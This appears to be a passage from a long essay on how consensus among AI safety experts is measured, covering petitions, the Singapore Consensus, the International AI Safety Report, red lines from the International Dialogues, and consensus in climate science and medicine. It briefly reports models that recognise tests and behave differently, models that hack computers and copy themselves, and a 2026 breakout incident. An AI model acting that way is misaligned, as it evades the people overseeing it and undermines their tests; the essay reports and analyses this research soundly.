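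Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also made claims about what their colleagues believe. Fortune reported that recent incidents had spooked "many researchers within the labs". Insiders hear conversations that pollsters don't, so such reports deserve some weight, but people in this field have a poor record of guessing each other's views. AE Studio's respondents misjudged their own community on several questions, and Bensinger's forecast of safety researchers' answers was far off. Worried employees also tend to talk to each other. Marks's claim about seniority would be easy to check with an anonymous staff poll that recorded rank. The signatures can't confirm it, because the organisers may have approached senior people first.

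Coxon and Hubinger, who both issued warnings in September, had already signed the July petition, so they don't add independent voices to it. Coxon's resignation does show that he believes what he says, though he could still be mistaken. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, giving up much more than anyone did by signing a statement their employer endorsed.

Changes of mind are more informative than repeated convictions because they suggest that something new persuaded the person. Christiano attributed his concern to recent progress. Amodei went from signing a request for tools in July to arguing for a slowdown in September. The list of signatures barely reflected these changes, since people who had already signed had no way to record a stronger view. It had 1,324 names by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and only 62 more by 19 September,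 after the field's most public week of alarm.

### Statements from the other side

Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have also organised, though less often. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 people signed a July 2023 letter describing AI as a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. The letter was organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing, and had nearly four times as many names as the CAIS statement had on its first day. Neither that ratio nor the 71,390 signatures of 2025 shows whether most experts accept or reject the extinction risk.

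In July 2026, a few days before *Pacing the Frontier*, another industry letter defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. The two letters represent rival political camps to some extent, since open models are harder for a government to slow down. But they don't contradict each other, since a researcher could want both open models and a way to slow or stop AI development in an emergency.

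Nobody seems to have organised a letter for employees of frontier companies who reject *Pacing the Frontier*. This is weak evidence that few employees reject it. The request changes nothing immediately, so opponents have little reason to campaign against it, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they would be publicly contradicting their employer. Organisers could look for opponents by sending two opposing texts to the same random sample of staff and letting each person anonymously accept one, both or neither.

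## The Singapore Consensus and other negotiated documents

People who negotiate a longer document can object to passages and get them changed, while those who are asked to sign a short statement can only accept or reject it as written. The best-known negotiated text on technical AI safety is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which more than 100 people helped shape in spring 2025. It describes what researchers should work on and takes no position on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

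### How the document came about

Singapore's government held a conference called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the conference, says that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. It lists the contributors but doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. About a tenth of the contributors worked for the large American AI companies, and about as many at Chinese universities and research institutes. The rest included other academics, nonprofit staff and government officials. Well-known alignment researchers, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, were a minority.

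Before the conference, a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft and sent it to all the participants for comment. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The draft took its material from the first International AI Safety Report, published that January, and from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency.

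The organisers published the result on 8 May, 12 days after the conference, and posted it to arXiv in June. That schedule left little time for anyone to propose a different structure. Participants could improve the committee's list, but a few people had written the version they started from.

The organisers also wanted to show agreement. On the conference's website, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the document's aim as "to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. Tegmark told Euronews that the Paris AI summit that February had left people with the false impression that there was no agreement about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. This aim is not improper, but organisers who want to demonstrate agreement are likely to choose topics on which people agree.

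Song and colleagues describe the document as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and it doesn't claim that every participant endorses every line. They also note that contributors gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers. A name on the list therefore shows that someone took part, but it is weaker evidence that they agree with any particular sentence than a signature under the one-sentence statement of 2023.

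### What it asks researchers to do

The document's three main parts cover measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use.

In its part on **risk assessment**, the Singapore Consensus calls for more "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. It also calls for secure ways for outsiders to test a company's models. Ideally, the testers could not copy the model, and the company would not learn exactly which tests they ran, so it could not prepare the model for them.

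The part on **development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it works as specified. One priority is to make safeguards harder to remove from models that anyone can download. Song and colleagues note that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo existing safeguards. Another priority is to build "model organisms", which are AI systems with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. Researchers can then test whether a safety method detects the known flaw.

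The part on **control** includes off-switches, which are hard to design because a system may run on many machines at once, or may be driving a car when someone wants to shut it down. This part also covers *scalable oversight*, or ways for people and weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In one proposal, two capable systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less capable judge.

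The document is unusually careful about terms. Song and colleagues note that researchers use "alignment" in several incompatible ways. A common definition refers to an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists mostly don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any. In practice, they write, current research deals only with behaviour. This matters when using the document as evidence about alignment, because two contributors can both support "alignment research" in this sense and still disagree about whether its success would make a system safe. One may think only good behaviour counts, while the other fears that a well-behaved system may hide bad goals.

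### Research that rivals might share

Some of the participants' employers compete fiercely, and so do some of their governments. The document therefore focuses on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that rivals would gain from sharing. It uses aviation as a model. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. The suggested areas for AI include reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and methods for verifying that others are keeping an agreement.

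A simple calculation shows when this works. A company gains from giving a safety method to a rival if

fall in the rival's accident risk × cost of such an accident to the company > competitive advantage lost

Suppose the method would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would cost the first company $10 billion through lost trust and stricter regulation. Sharing the method is then worth $100 million to the first company. It should share a method for reporting incidents, which gives away almost nothing, but not one that would also greatly improve the rival's products.

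Some safety research fails this test. Song and colleagues warn that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities from a model could be too sensitive to share, even though testers need them. Scalable oversight is another difficult case, because a company that can supervise stronger systems can also train and sell them.

The calculation also shows why rivals could agree on sharing the method without agreeing about the danger. A company that thinks the method would cut the risk by only a hundredth as much would value sharing it at $1 million, and would still share it if the cost were close to zero.

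### What kind of consensus it is

Researchers can agree that a topic deserves study much more easily than they can agree on how dangerous AI is or which methods will work. The 2025 Singapore Consensus is therefore evidence of agreement on research topics, but not on those other questions.

| Claim | What the 2025 document offers |
|---|---|
| These topics deserve research | Broad agreement, according to the organisers |
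| AI is likely to escape human control | An explicit statement that experts don't agree |
| Known methods will work on AI far more capable than people | No such claim, and a warning that scalable oversight might not |
| Some topics should come before others | No ranking |

The second row is the closest the document comes to recording dissent. It quotes the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. That describes disagreement across the field, but the document doesn't report any objections or votes by its own contributors.

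Without a vote, readers can't tell from the phrase "broad consensus" how much opposition it took to change a passage. Suppose a single objection was enough to remove a sentence. If 100 people read the sentence and each independently had a 5% chance of rejecting it, the chance that all of them would accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A claim that 95% of researchers accept would almost never survive, and the document would contain only what hardly anyone disputes. If the writers could instead overrule 20 of the 100, the document could contain claims that a fifth of the participants reject.

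One way to avoid this problem is the Delphi method, which Song and colleagues list among the techniques for assessing AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own, often over several rounds. Some medical consensus conferences work similarly and publish the level of support for each recommendation. The Singapore organisers report no such procedure for their own list.

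The lack of a ranking matters because the list is long. The 2025 document has about 25 numbered topics at its most detailed level, many of which contain several lines of research. If the roughly 600 people who did technical safety work that year were spread evenly across them, each topic would have about 24 people. A funder with enough money for three topics could not tell from the document which three to choose, because it presents all the topics as worthwhile.

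The organisers might not have been able to produce a ranking even if they had tried. Suppose three researchers agree that evaluations, interpretability and oversight all deserve support, but rank them differently:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | Evaluations | Interpretability | Oversight |
| Researcher B | Interpretability | Oversight | Evaluations |
| Researcher C | Oversight | Evaluations | Interpretability |

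Suppose that in a group of three, two members prefer evaluations to interpretability, two prefer interpretability to oversight, and two prefer oversight to evaluations. Whichever topic the group puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. This old problem in voting theory means that a group can agree completely on what belongs on a list even when no order matches the majority's preference between every pair of items.

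*Expert Survey* (2025), from the same spring, gives some idea of the disagreements that a list of topics can hide. It asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security, and their ratings differed more about how to put safety mechanisms into practice than about how to evaluate risks. Three of the ten most disputed areas concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure, which the survey team took as a sign of fundamental disagreement about how to make progress there. The Singapore document also covers hardware, including chips that could report what is running on them or block certain jobs. It presents the remaining obstacles as mostly engineering problems, and a reader would not guess that specialists disagree about this area more than most.

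The organisers made agreement easier by leaving out policy. The document doesn't discuss whether governments should license AI companies, slow them down or prohibit superintelligence, the questions over which the statements of 2023 to 2026 gained and lost signatories. This omission helps explain how Malo Bourgon of the pessimistic MIRI could be listed as a contributor alongside staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. All of them could want more research on how to control AI, though some may want it so that companies can build more powerful systems safely, and others because they believe nobody should build such systems until the research succeeds.

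The document is still useful to governments that want to fund safety research, because they need to know which topics exist and which ones serious researchers regard as respectable. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, describes the document as a shared research agenda and a common language for countries that want to cooperate, and it serves those purposes reasonably well. The paper also says that many of the world's leading minds agree that robust safety research is essential, which is a fair summary of what the process established. The AI Impacts surveys had already shown majority support for such research, so the Singapore document adds new information only about the research topics.

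### The 2026 revision

The organisers called the Consensus a living document and have since revised it. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* dates a second meeting to 17–19 May 2026. The meeting was held on the Singapore island of Sentosa, and Teo (2026) welcomed the participants on behalf of the government in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. The revised Consensus is dated July 2026.

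*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) again lists more than 100 contributors, this time from 13 countries. The committee in charge grew from eight people to 14. The new members include an IMDA official and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up. The contributors also include staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2025 list named none of these companies, and its Chinese contributors came almost entirely from universities and research institutes.

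The largest change to the contents is a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers how society can prepare for AI failures and misuse and recover from them. The 2025 version gave the subject one paragraph at the end of the part on control. Bengio and colleagues explain that the growing number of incidents shows prevention isn't enough. For example, they want software vulnerabilities to be fixed faster and orders for synthetic DNA to be screened. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

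The new version also treats some problems as much more pressing. Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. They call AI systems that undermine human control a major practical challenge for safety testing, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also warn that developers now use AI inside their companies to supervise other AI, although nobody has verified that the supervising AI is aligned.

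The 2025 section on loss of control stated that experts disagreed about how likely it was, and quoted the range of opinion. The 2026 section leaves this out and says instead that there are "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. Readers who compare the two might conclude that experts have come to agree. The surveys suggest they haven't, since estimates at the Summit on Existential Security that February were still very far apart. The writers may just have wanted the space for new experiments, but the earlier version was more informative on this point.

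The conclusion is more candid about priorities than before. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the research. Both can be true if "priorities" means a set of worthwhile topics, but most readers would expect a list of priorities to show what comes first. A new summary for policymakers picks out the directions that "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but doesn't explain how the experts reached that judgement.

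The conclusion also lists as limits that the contributors drafted the text in English and represent only some parts of the world. It acknowledges that a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to safety. Years before some recent incidents, researchers had predicted incidents of that kind and knew how to prevent them, but companies had too little incentive to act. A consensus on research can't settle how to change those incentives.

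### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which both versions of the Singapore Consensus draw on, handles disagreement differently. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, and it can say that experts are divided. Governments asked for such a report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK government chose Bengio to chair it.

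Governments have a larger formal role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) than in the Singapore Consensus. The report lists 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated people to an advisory panel. The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Many of the report's writers work at American universities, however. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

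The nominees can comment on the report but not veto it. More than 30 writers prepare the text, specialists check early drafts, and then senior advisers, the panel, AI companies and civil society organisations review a combined version. The writers use the feedback "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. Bengio, the chair, bears final responsibility. A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it, so strictly speaking nobody has endorsed the whole text.

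An advantage of that arrangement is that sceptics can take part. The senior advisers for the second edition, published in February 2026, include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They also include Arvind Narayanan, who publicly argued against that statement, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. These four would probably not all sign any one sentence about extinction, but they could all advise on a text that describes what each side thinks.

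The second edition describes several disagreements of this kind:

- Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others think that automation could greatly reduce employment and wages.
- Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity.
- Progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. The writers use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to illustrate the range, along with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

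This is more useful than a single agreed sentence because readers can see where the uncertainty lies. But "some experts" could mean half the field or three people. The first edition sorted opinion on loss of control into three groups without indicating their size. Survey data is still needed to find out how many researchers consider a catastrophe implausible.

The report does state some points as settled, including that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report* had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, and both versions of the Singapore Consensus repeat it. Agreement on this point is probably real, because people who disagree completely about the future can still accept the same description of the present. But this kind of agreement also goes out of date most easily. The second edition covers evidence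 published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the OpenAI breakout disclosed in July 2026. People regained control, so this was not the permanent loss of control the report describes, but a reader in late 2026 shouldn't rely on a judgement based on year-old evidence.

### Red lines from the International Dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in China, convened them, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises them. The group met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. After each of these meetings, participants issued a short statement and signed it by name. The scientists attend by invitation, and governments have no formal say in who attends or what the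 group agrees.

The Beijing meeting produced the best-known one, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It names five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do:

- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
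- carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines

This list goes further than the Singapore Consensus in one respect, because it covers what is unacceptable as well as what is worth studying. It also addresses alignment and control more directly than any of the one-sentence statements. Senior scientists in China and the West signed it even though their governments often treat each other's AI programmes as a threat, which makes their agreement informative.

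The words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" are open to interpretation, however, and the statement sets no test for any of the lines. People could therefore disagree about whether AI has already crossed the first one. As evidence, Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2026 Singapore document experiments by Air and colleagues in which language models hacked into computers and copied themselves without help. Someone could argue that this ability crosses the line, and someone else could reply that the researchers approved the copying by setting up the experiment. Companies that use AI to automate their own research could make a similar defence, because they have approved that too.

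Scientists agreed that there should be red lines before they agreed on where to draw them. More than two years after the Beijing meeting, the 2026 Singapore Consensus still listed defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control as a research priority. Three members of its committee had convened the dialogues with Bengio, so they knew the Beijing list well.

### How separate the three documents are

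The three projects differ in who selects the participants and in what those participants can put on record.

| | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report | International Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects participants | The organisers of a government conference | The chair's team selects writers; governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | The scientists who convene the meetings |
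| Role of governments | Singapore hosts, and its officials help to write | They requested the report and nominate advisers; the UK helps to run it | None formally |
| What participants agree on | Topics for research | A description of the evidence | Principles and demands |
| Does it record disagreement? | Rarely | Yes, but without numbers | No |

These three groups of experts overlap, so their compatible conclusions are not fully independent. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the dialogues, and all four sat on the committee for the 2026 Singapore document. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three are among its senior advisers. Two of the lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2026 edition of the report. The Singapore drafts took much of their content from that report.

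The overlap is understandable, since few people have both the standing and the contacts to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. But it limits what agreement between the documents can show. If all three warn that current tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour, that may be because the evidence is strong, but it may also be because some of the same people wrote or approved the warning each time.

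Other conveners could easily check this by asking a random sample of safety researchers who had no part in any of the three projects to rank the Singapore list of topics and add any that were missing. They could then publish the results, including the number of people who disagreed. If the missing topics were few and minor, the claim of consensus would be much stronger.

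## When agreement among scientists counts as evidence

The three negotiated documents on AI safety share several contributors, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Philosophers of science have studied when agreement among experts gives an outsider a reason to believe them. Climate scientists and doctors have spent decades measuring agreement in their fields or trying to produce it.

### Rival explanations

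Experts may agree because they know something, but there are other possible reasons. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that outsiders should infer knowledge from a consensus only if knowledge is the best explanation for it. They first have to rule out three others:

- luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped watch
- misleading evidence or bias that pushes people towards the same mistake
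- strategy, when experts hide their disagreements to achieve a goal

Miller's example of strategy is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who wrote it disagreed about safe doses but publicly appeared to agree. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

People with quite different biases can still settle on the same error, as doctors did with stomach ulcers. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, they agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. Miller traces this agreement to several unrelated causes. A prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course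 of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation.

For agreement to count as evidence, the experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms, which Miller calls *social calibration*. Physicists meet this condition on quantum mechanics because they all use the same mathematics. Their consensus covers whatever the mathematics predicts, even though they disagree about what the theory implies about reality. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations conference on population arguably didn't meet it, because they endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" that each country could interpret in its own way. Surveys also risk failing to meet it. The philosopher Steve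 Fuller, whom Miller discusses, treats agreement among random survey respondents as the standard case of an "accidental" consensus, since pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way.

Different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the same conclusion, without anyone ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller requires only apparent convergence because scientists have several methods of weighing mixed evidence, and these can give different answers.

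The last condition is social diversity. Suppose several kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies paid for every one of them. The studies still agree, but their funding now explains the agreement better than shared knowledge does. A trustworthy consensus would include researchers with different funders, interests and backgrounds. Diversity also helps protect against biases nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

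A community can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. If it fails them, its conclusion may still be true, but the agreement adds nothing to the arguments for it. But outsiders need to know a good deal about the evidence to tell whether it converges, and people usually defer to experts because they lack that knowledge.

### Vickers's 95% threshold

Another philosopher, Peter Vickers, tries to avoid this difficulty in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) by looking only at the scientists, not the evidence. He proposes that a claim is secure if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact, and if that community is large, international and diverse. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* adds that the scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging. Vickers regards such agreement as the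 best available substitute for studying all the evidence oneself, which would take decades. The examples in *How to identify a scientific fact* (2022), on Oxford University Press's blog, include continental drift and the fact that the Sun is a star.

Vickers's main argument is that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai explains that the threshold is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim with 80% support may also prove permanent. Scientists gain prestige by finding errors, which makes near-unanimity hard to reach while real doubts remain. But Vickers accepts that scientists may also agree because others do, and relies in the end on the historical record. Alai objects that the record would be weaker support if social pressure alone could produce 95% agreement.

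The record is also hard to check. Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the criteria long ago. If they were 30 independent tests, a rule that fails 5% of the time would still hold for all of them about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Nobody polled the scientists of 1900 or 1950, so if an old consensus turns out to be wrong, a defender of the threshold can say that support never reached 95%. The defender can also say that the community wasn't diverse enough. In the decades before geologists accepted continental drift, for instance, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss it, while South Africans were more open to it. This is a good reason to insist on an international community, but it also shows how easily defenders can use the criteria to exclude counterexamples after the fact.

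### A ten-second poll

A threshold of 95% is useful only if someone can measure agreement that precisely. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do so. In June 2023, philosophers and social scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, nearly all at their own institutions. The very short email linked to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

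The team received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%. That is more than double the rate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The team attributes the higher rate to the short format and the invitations from colleagues.

In a survey by Vickers and colleagues, only 93.2% of scientists agreed that it is beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. This fell short of Vickers's own threshold, even though scientists had hardly any serious doubt about the cause. A lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, because physicists agreed at about the same rate (93.5%). Vickers and colleagues suggest instead that some scientists hold on principle that nothing is beyond reasonable doubt, that some enjoy being contrary, and that listing "strongly disagree" as the first option may have affected the answers. One respondent thought that a virus triggers the disease, but that lifestyle and other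 illnesses are also causes.

At CONICET, Argentina's national research institution, agreement was only 78%. Six months later, the team asked again with a new Spanish sentence, which said that scientific evidence shows us that a virus causes COVID-19. Of 143 respondents, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The first version's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" had apparently sounded odd in Spanish. The first invitation had also come from someone who introduced herself as a philosopher, so respondents may have thought she was testing their philosophy. The wording or context moved agreement by about 21 points on a question with a known answer, far more than the gap between a solid consensus and a doubtful one on Vickers's scale.

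People who answered late agreed less often. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 answers, which implies about 89% among the remaining 2,302. If those who never answered agreed at the same rate as these late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that pollsters should compare results with a baseline rather than a fixed threshold. If 93% of scientists agree with an established fact, then 93% agreement with another statement, presented in the same way, should count as a solid consensus. This is sensible, but a single statement is a weak baseline. A pollster would also want to know how disputed claims score with the same method, since 93% agreement is little evidence of consensus if some disputed claims reach 88%.

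Vickers and colleagues also point out that the significance of a list of dissenters depends on the size of the group they come from. More than 1,000 people with scientific or technical training have signed a statement doubting the theory of evolution. On a definition of "scientist" broad enough to include all of them, the world has at least 10 million, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. In a field of a few thousand specialists, 500 dissenters could be important.

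### Climate science: counting papers

Climate science is the best-studied case of scientific agreement, and researchers have measured it both by counting papers and by polling scientists.

The historian Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count in 2004. According to the US government page *Isn't there a lot of disagreement among climate scientists about global warming?*, she examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected the view that humans are warming the planet. She classed 75% as accepting that view, and the rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

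*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise with 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names.

| Position on human-caused warming | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorses it | 32.6% |
| Takes no position | 66.4% |
| Rejects it | 0.7% |
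| Uncertain | 0.3% |

The famous figure of 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position (32.6% out of 33.6%).

The two counts include some of the same papers, and comparing them shows how much the endorsement rate depends on how endorsement is defined. Cook and colleagues rated only 28% of the abstracts from Oreskes's search and period as endorsements, while Oreskes rated 75% that way. Oreskes had assumed that anyone who studies the effects of human-caused warming, or ways to reduce it, accepts that it exists. Neither count found any rejections among these papers.

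Critics object that the 97% figure leaves out two-thirds of the abstracts and combines strong claims with weak ones. In a critique reproduced in Ikon London Magazine, they complain that only 64 abstracts in Cook's data, or 0.5%, are categorized as explicitly stating that humans cause most of the warming.

Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers did the rating, replies that the broad definition was deliberate, because many people doubted that humans were causing warming at all. Cook and colleagues also emailed 8,547 authors asking them to rate their own papers. Only 14% responded, but they rated 2,142 papers, and 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. More than half of the papers with a neutral abstract endorsed it in the full text.

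The reply works well against the complaint about neutral abstracts. A paper on measuring polar ice has no more need to restate the cause of warming than an astronomy paper has to mention that the Earth orbits the Sun. The reply works less well against the complaint about strong and weak claims. The count supports the statement that humans are causing warming, but showing that scientists agree humans cause most of it requires other evidence.

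### Climate science: polling scientists

The first well-known poll of scientists on global warming, by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, appeared in 2009. They contacted more than 10,200 Earth scientists and received 3,146 answers (30.7%), about 90% of them from the United States, according to Weather Underground. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* reports that about 80% of respondents agreed that humans were causing global warming, as did 97.4% of the climate scientists who were actively publishing on the subject. That second group had only 77 people, 75 of whom agreed. The question asked whether human activity was a "significant" factor, which is a weaker claim than saying it was the main one.

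*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey ten years later, using the stronger claim that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Between 91% and 100% of respondents agreed, depending on their expertise. Among the 153 people whose expertise the team had confirmed independently, 151 agreed.

Climate specialists' higher agreement, like AI safety researchers' greater worry, could come from knowledge or from career choice. By the same calculation, career choice alone could raise agreement from 80% to 97.4% if believers were about nine times as likely as doubters to become climate scientists. That ratio seems too high, since many people study the climate for reasons unrelated to global warming. Agreement also rose among meteorologists, who are outside the specialism, from 64% in the first survey to 91% in the second, as one would expect if the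 specialists had seen the evidence earlier. AI safety specialists, by contrast, disagree about the size of the risk.

Paper counts and polls have different weaknesses. A scientist who publishes 30 papers counts many times in a paper count but only once in a poll. Journals might reject dissenting papers, which would distort a paper count but not an anonymous poll. Dissenters might ignore a pollster's email, but their published papers would still be counted. Both methods found around 97% agreement among researchers who publish on the subject, and two separate biases would have to be about the same size to produce that result by accident.

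### Consensus conferences in medicine

Medicine has tried to produce agreement as well as measure it. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held conferences on disputed treatments and tests. A panel with no stake in the question typically listened to specialists for a day or two, drafted a statement, and presented it to the public the next day. The conferences were meant to settle disputes early so that doctors could act on new research.

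The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that the conferences often came too late for that, because the evidence had usually settled the matter and most researchers already agreed by the time a panel met. The conference then mainly publicized the specialists' conclusion to ordinary doctors. For example, an NIH panel endorsed antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, ten years after Marshall's experiment on himself and after clinical trials had shown that killing the bacteria stopped most ulcers from returning. The panel's agreement helped family doctors but added almost nothing to the evidence from the trials.

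Panels that met earlier had trouble settling anything, because a few days of discussion couldn't make up for missing evidence. In January 1997, one declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Politicians and radiologists protested, and about two months later the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, recommended them anyway.

According to Miller, Solomon also has a more general doubt about consensus. If two theories can each explain or predict something that the other can't, scientists should divide their efforts between them in proportion to those successes. Consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare. On this view, organisers who push a field to agree too early may do harm by discouraging work on a theory that could turn out to be right.

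### Why a headcount overstates the evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of followers who believe whatever their guru tells them. Agreement among a thousand of them provides no more evidence than the guru's belief alone. Most scientists are more independent than these followers, but not fully independent, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. Statisticians have a formula for such intermediate cases, which they also use for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households.

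Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent people would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
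|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Even when the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, 1,000 people count for only about 10 independent ones. Adding more people can't raise the effective number above 10, because it never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of this size could arise if a tenth of the variance in each person's error came from a source they all share, such as an influential textbook.

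The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone is equally accurate, and every pair of people has the same correlation. Real scientists cluster in laboratories and schools of thought.
- The opinions are numerical estimates, and someone takes their simple average. For yes-or-no answers, a similar calculation shows how much the percentage would vary by chance, but not how likely the majority is to be right.
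- The errors average out to zero in the long run. The formula doesn't account for a constant bias that everyone shares, and averaging can't remove it.
- Someone knows *r*. Measuring it requires the right answers to a set of past questions, so on a new and unresolved question people can only guess.

The correlation *r* is between people's errors, not their answers, so a high level of agreement can't show by itself whether *r* is high or low. Chemists, for example, all give the same formula for water without sharing a mistake.

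Sharing sources can sometimes help. Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence because scientists who discuss their work and divide it up often get better results than those who work alone. Suppose ten researchers work separately and each has a typical error of 10 points. Their average has a typical error of about 3.2 points. If they pool their data, each one's error might fall to 3 points while the correlation between their errors rises to 0.8. Together they would then be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent opinions, but the typical error of their average would fall to about 2.7 points.

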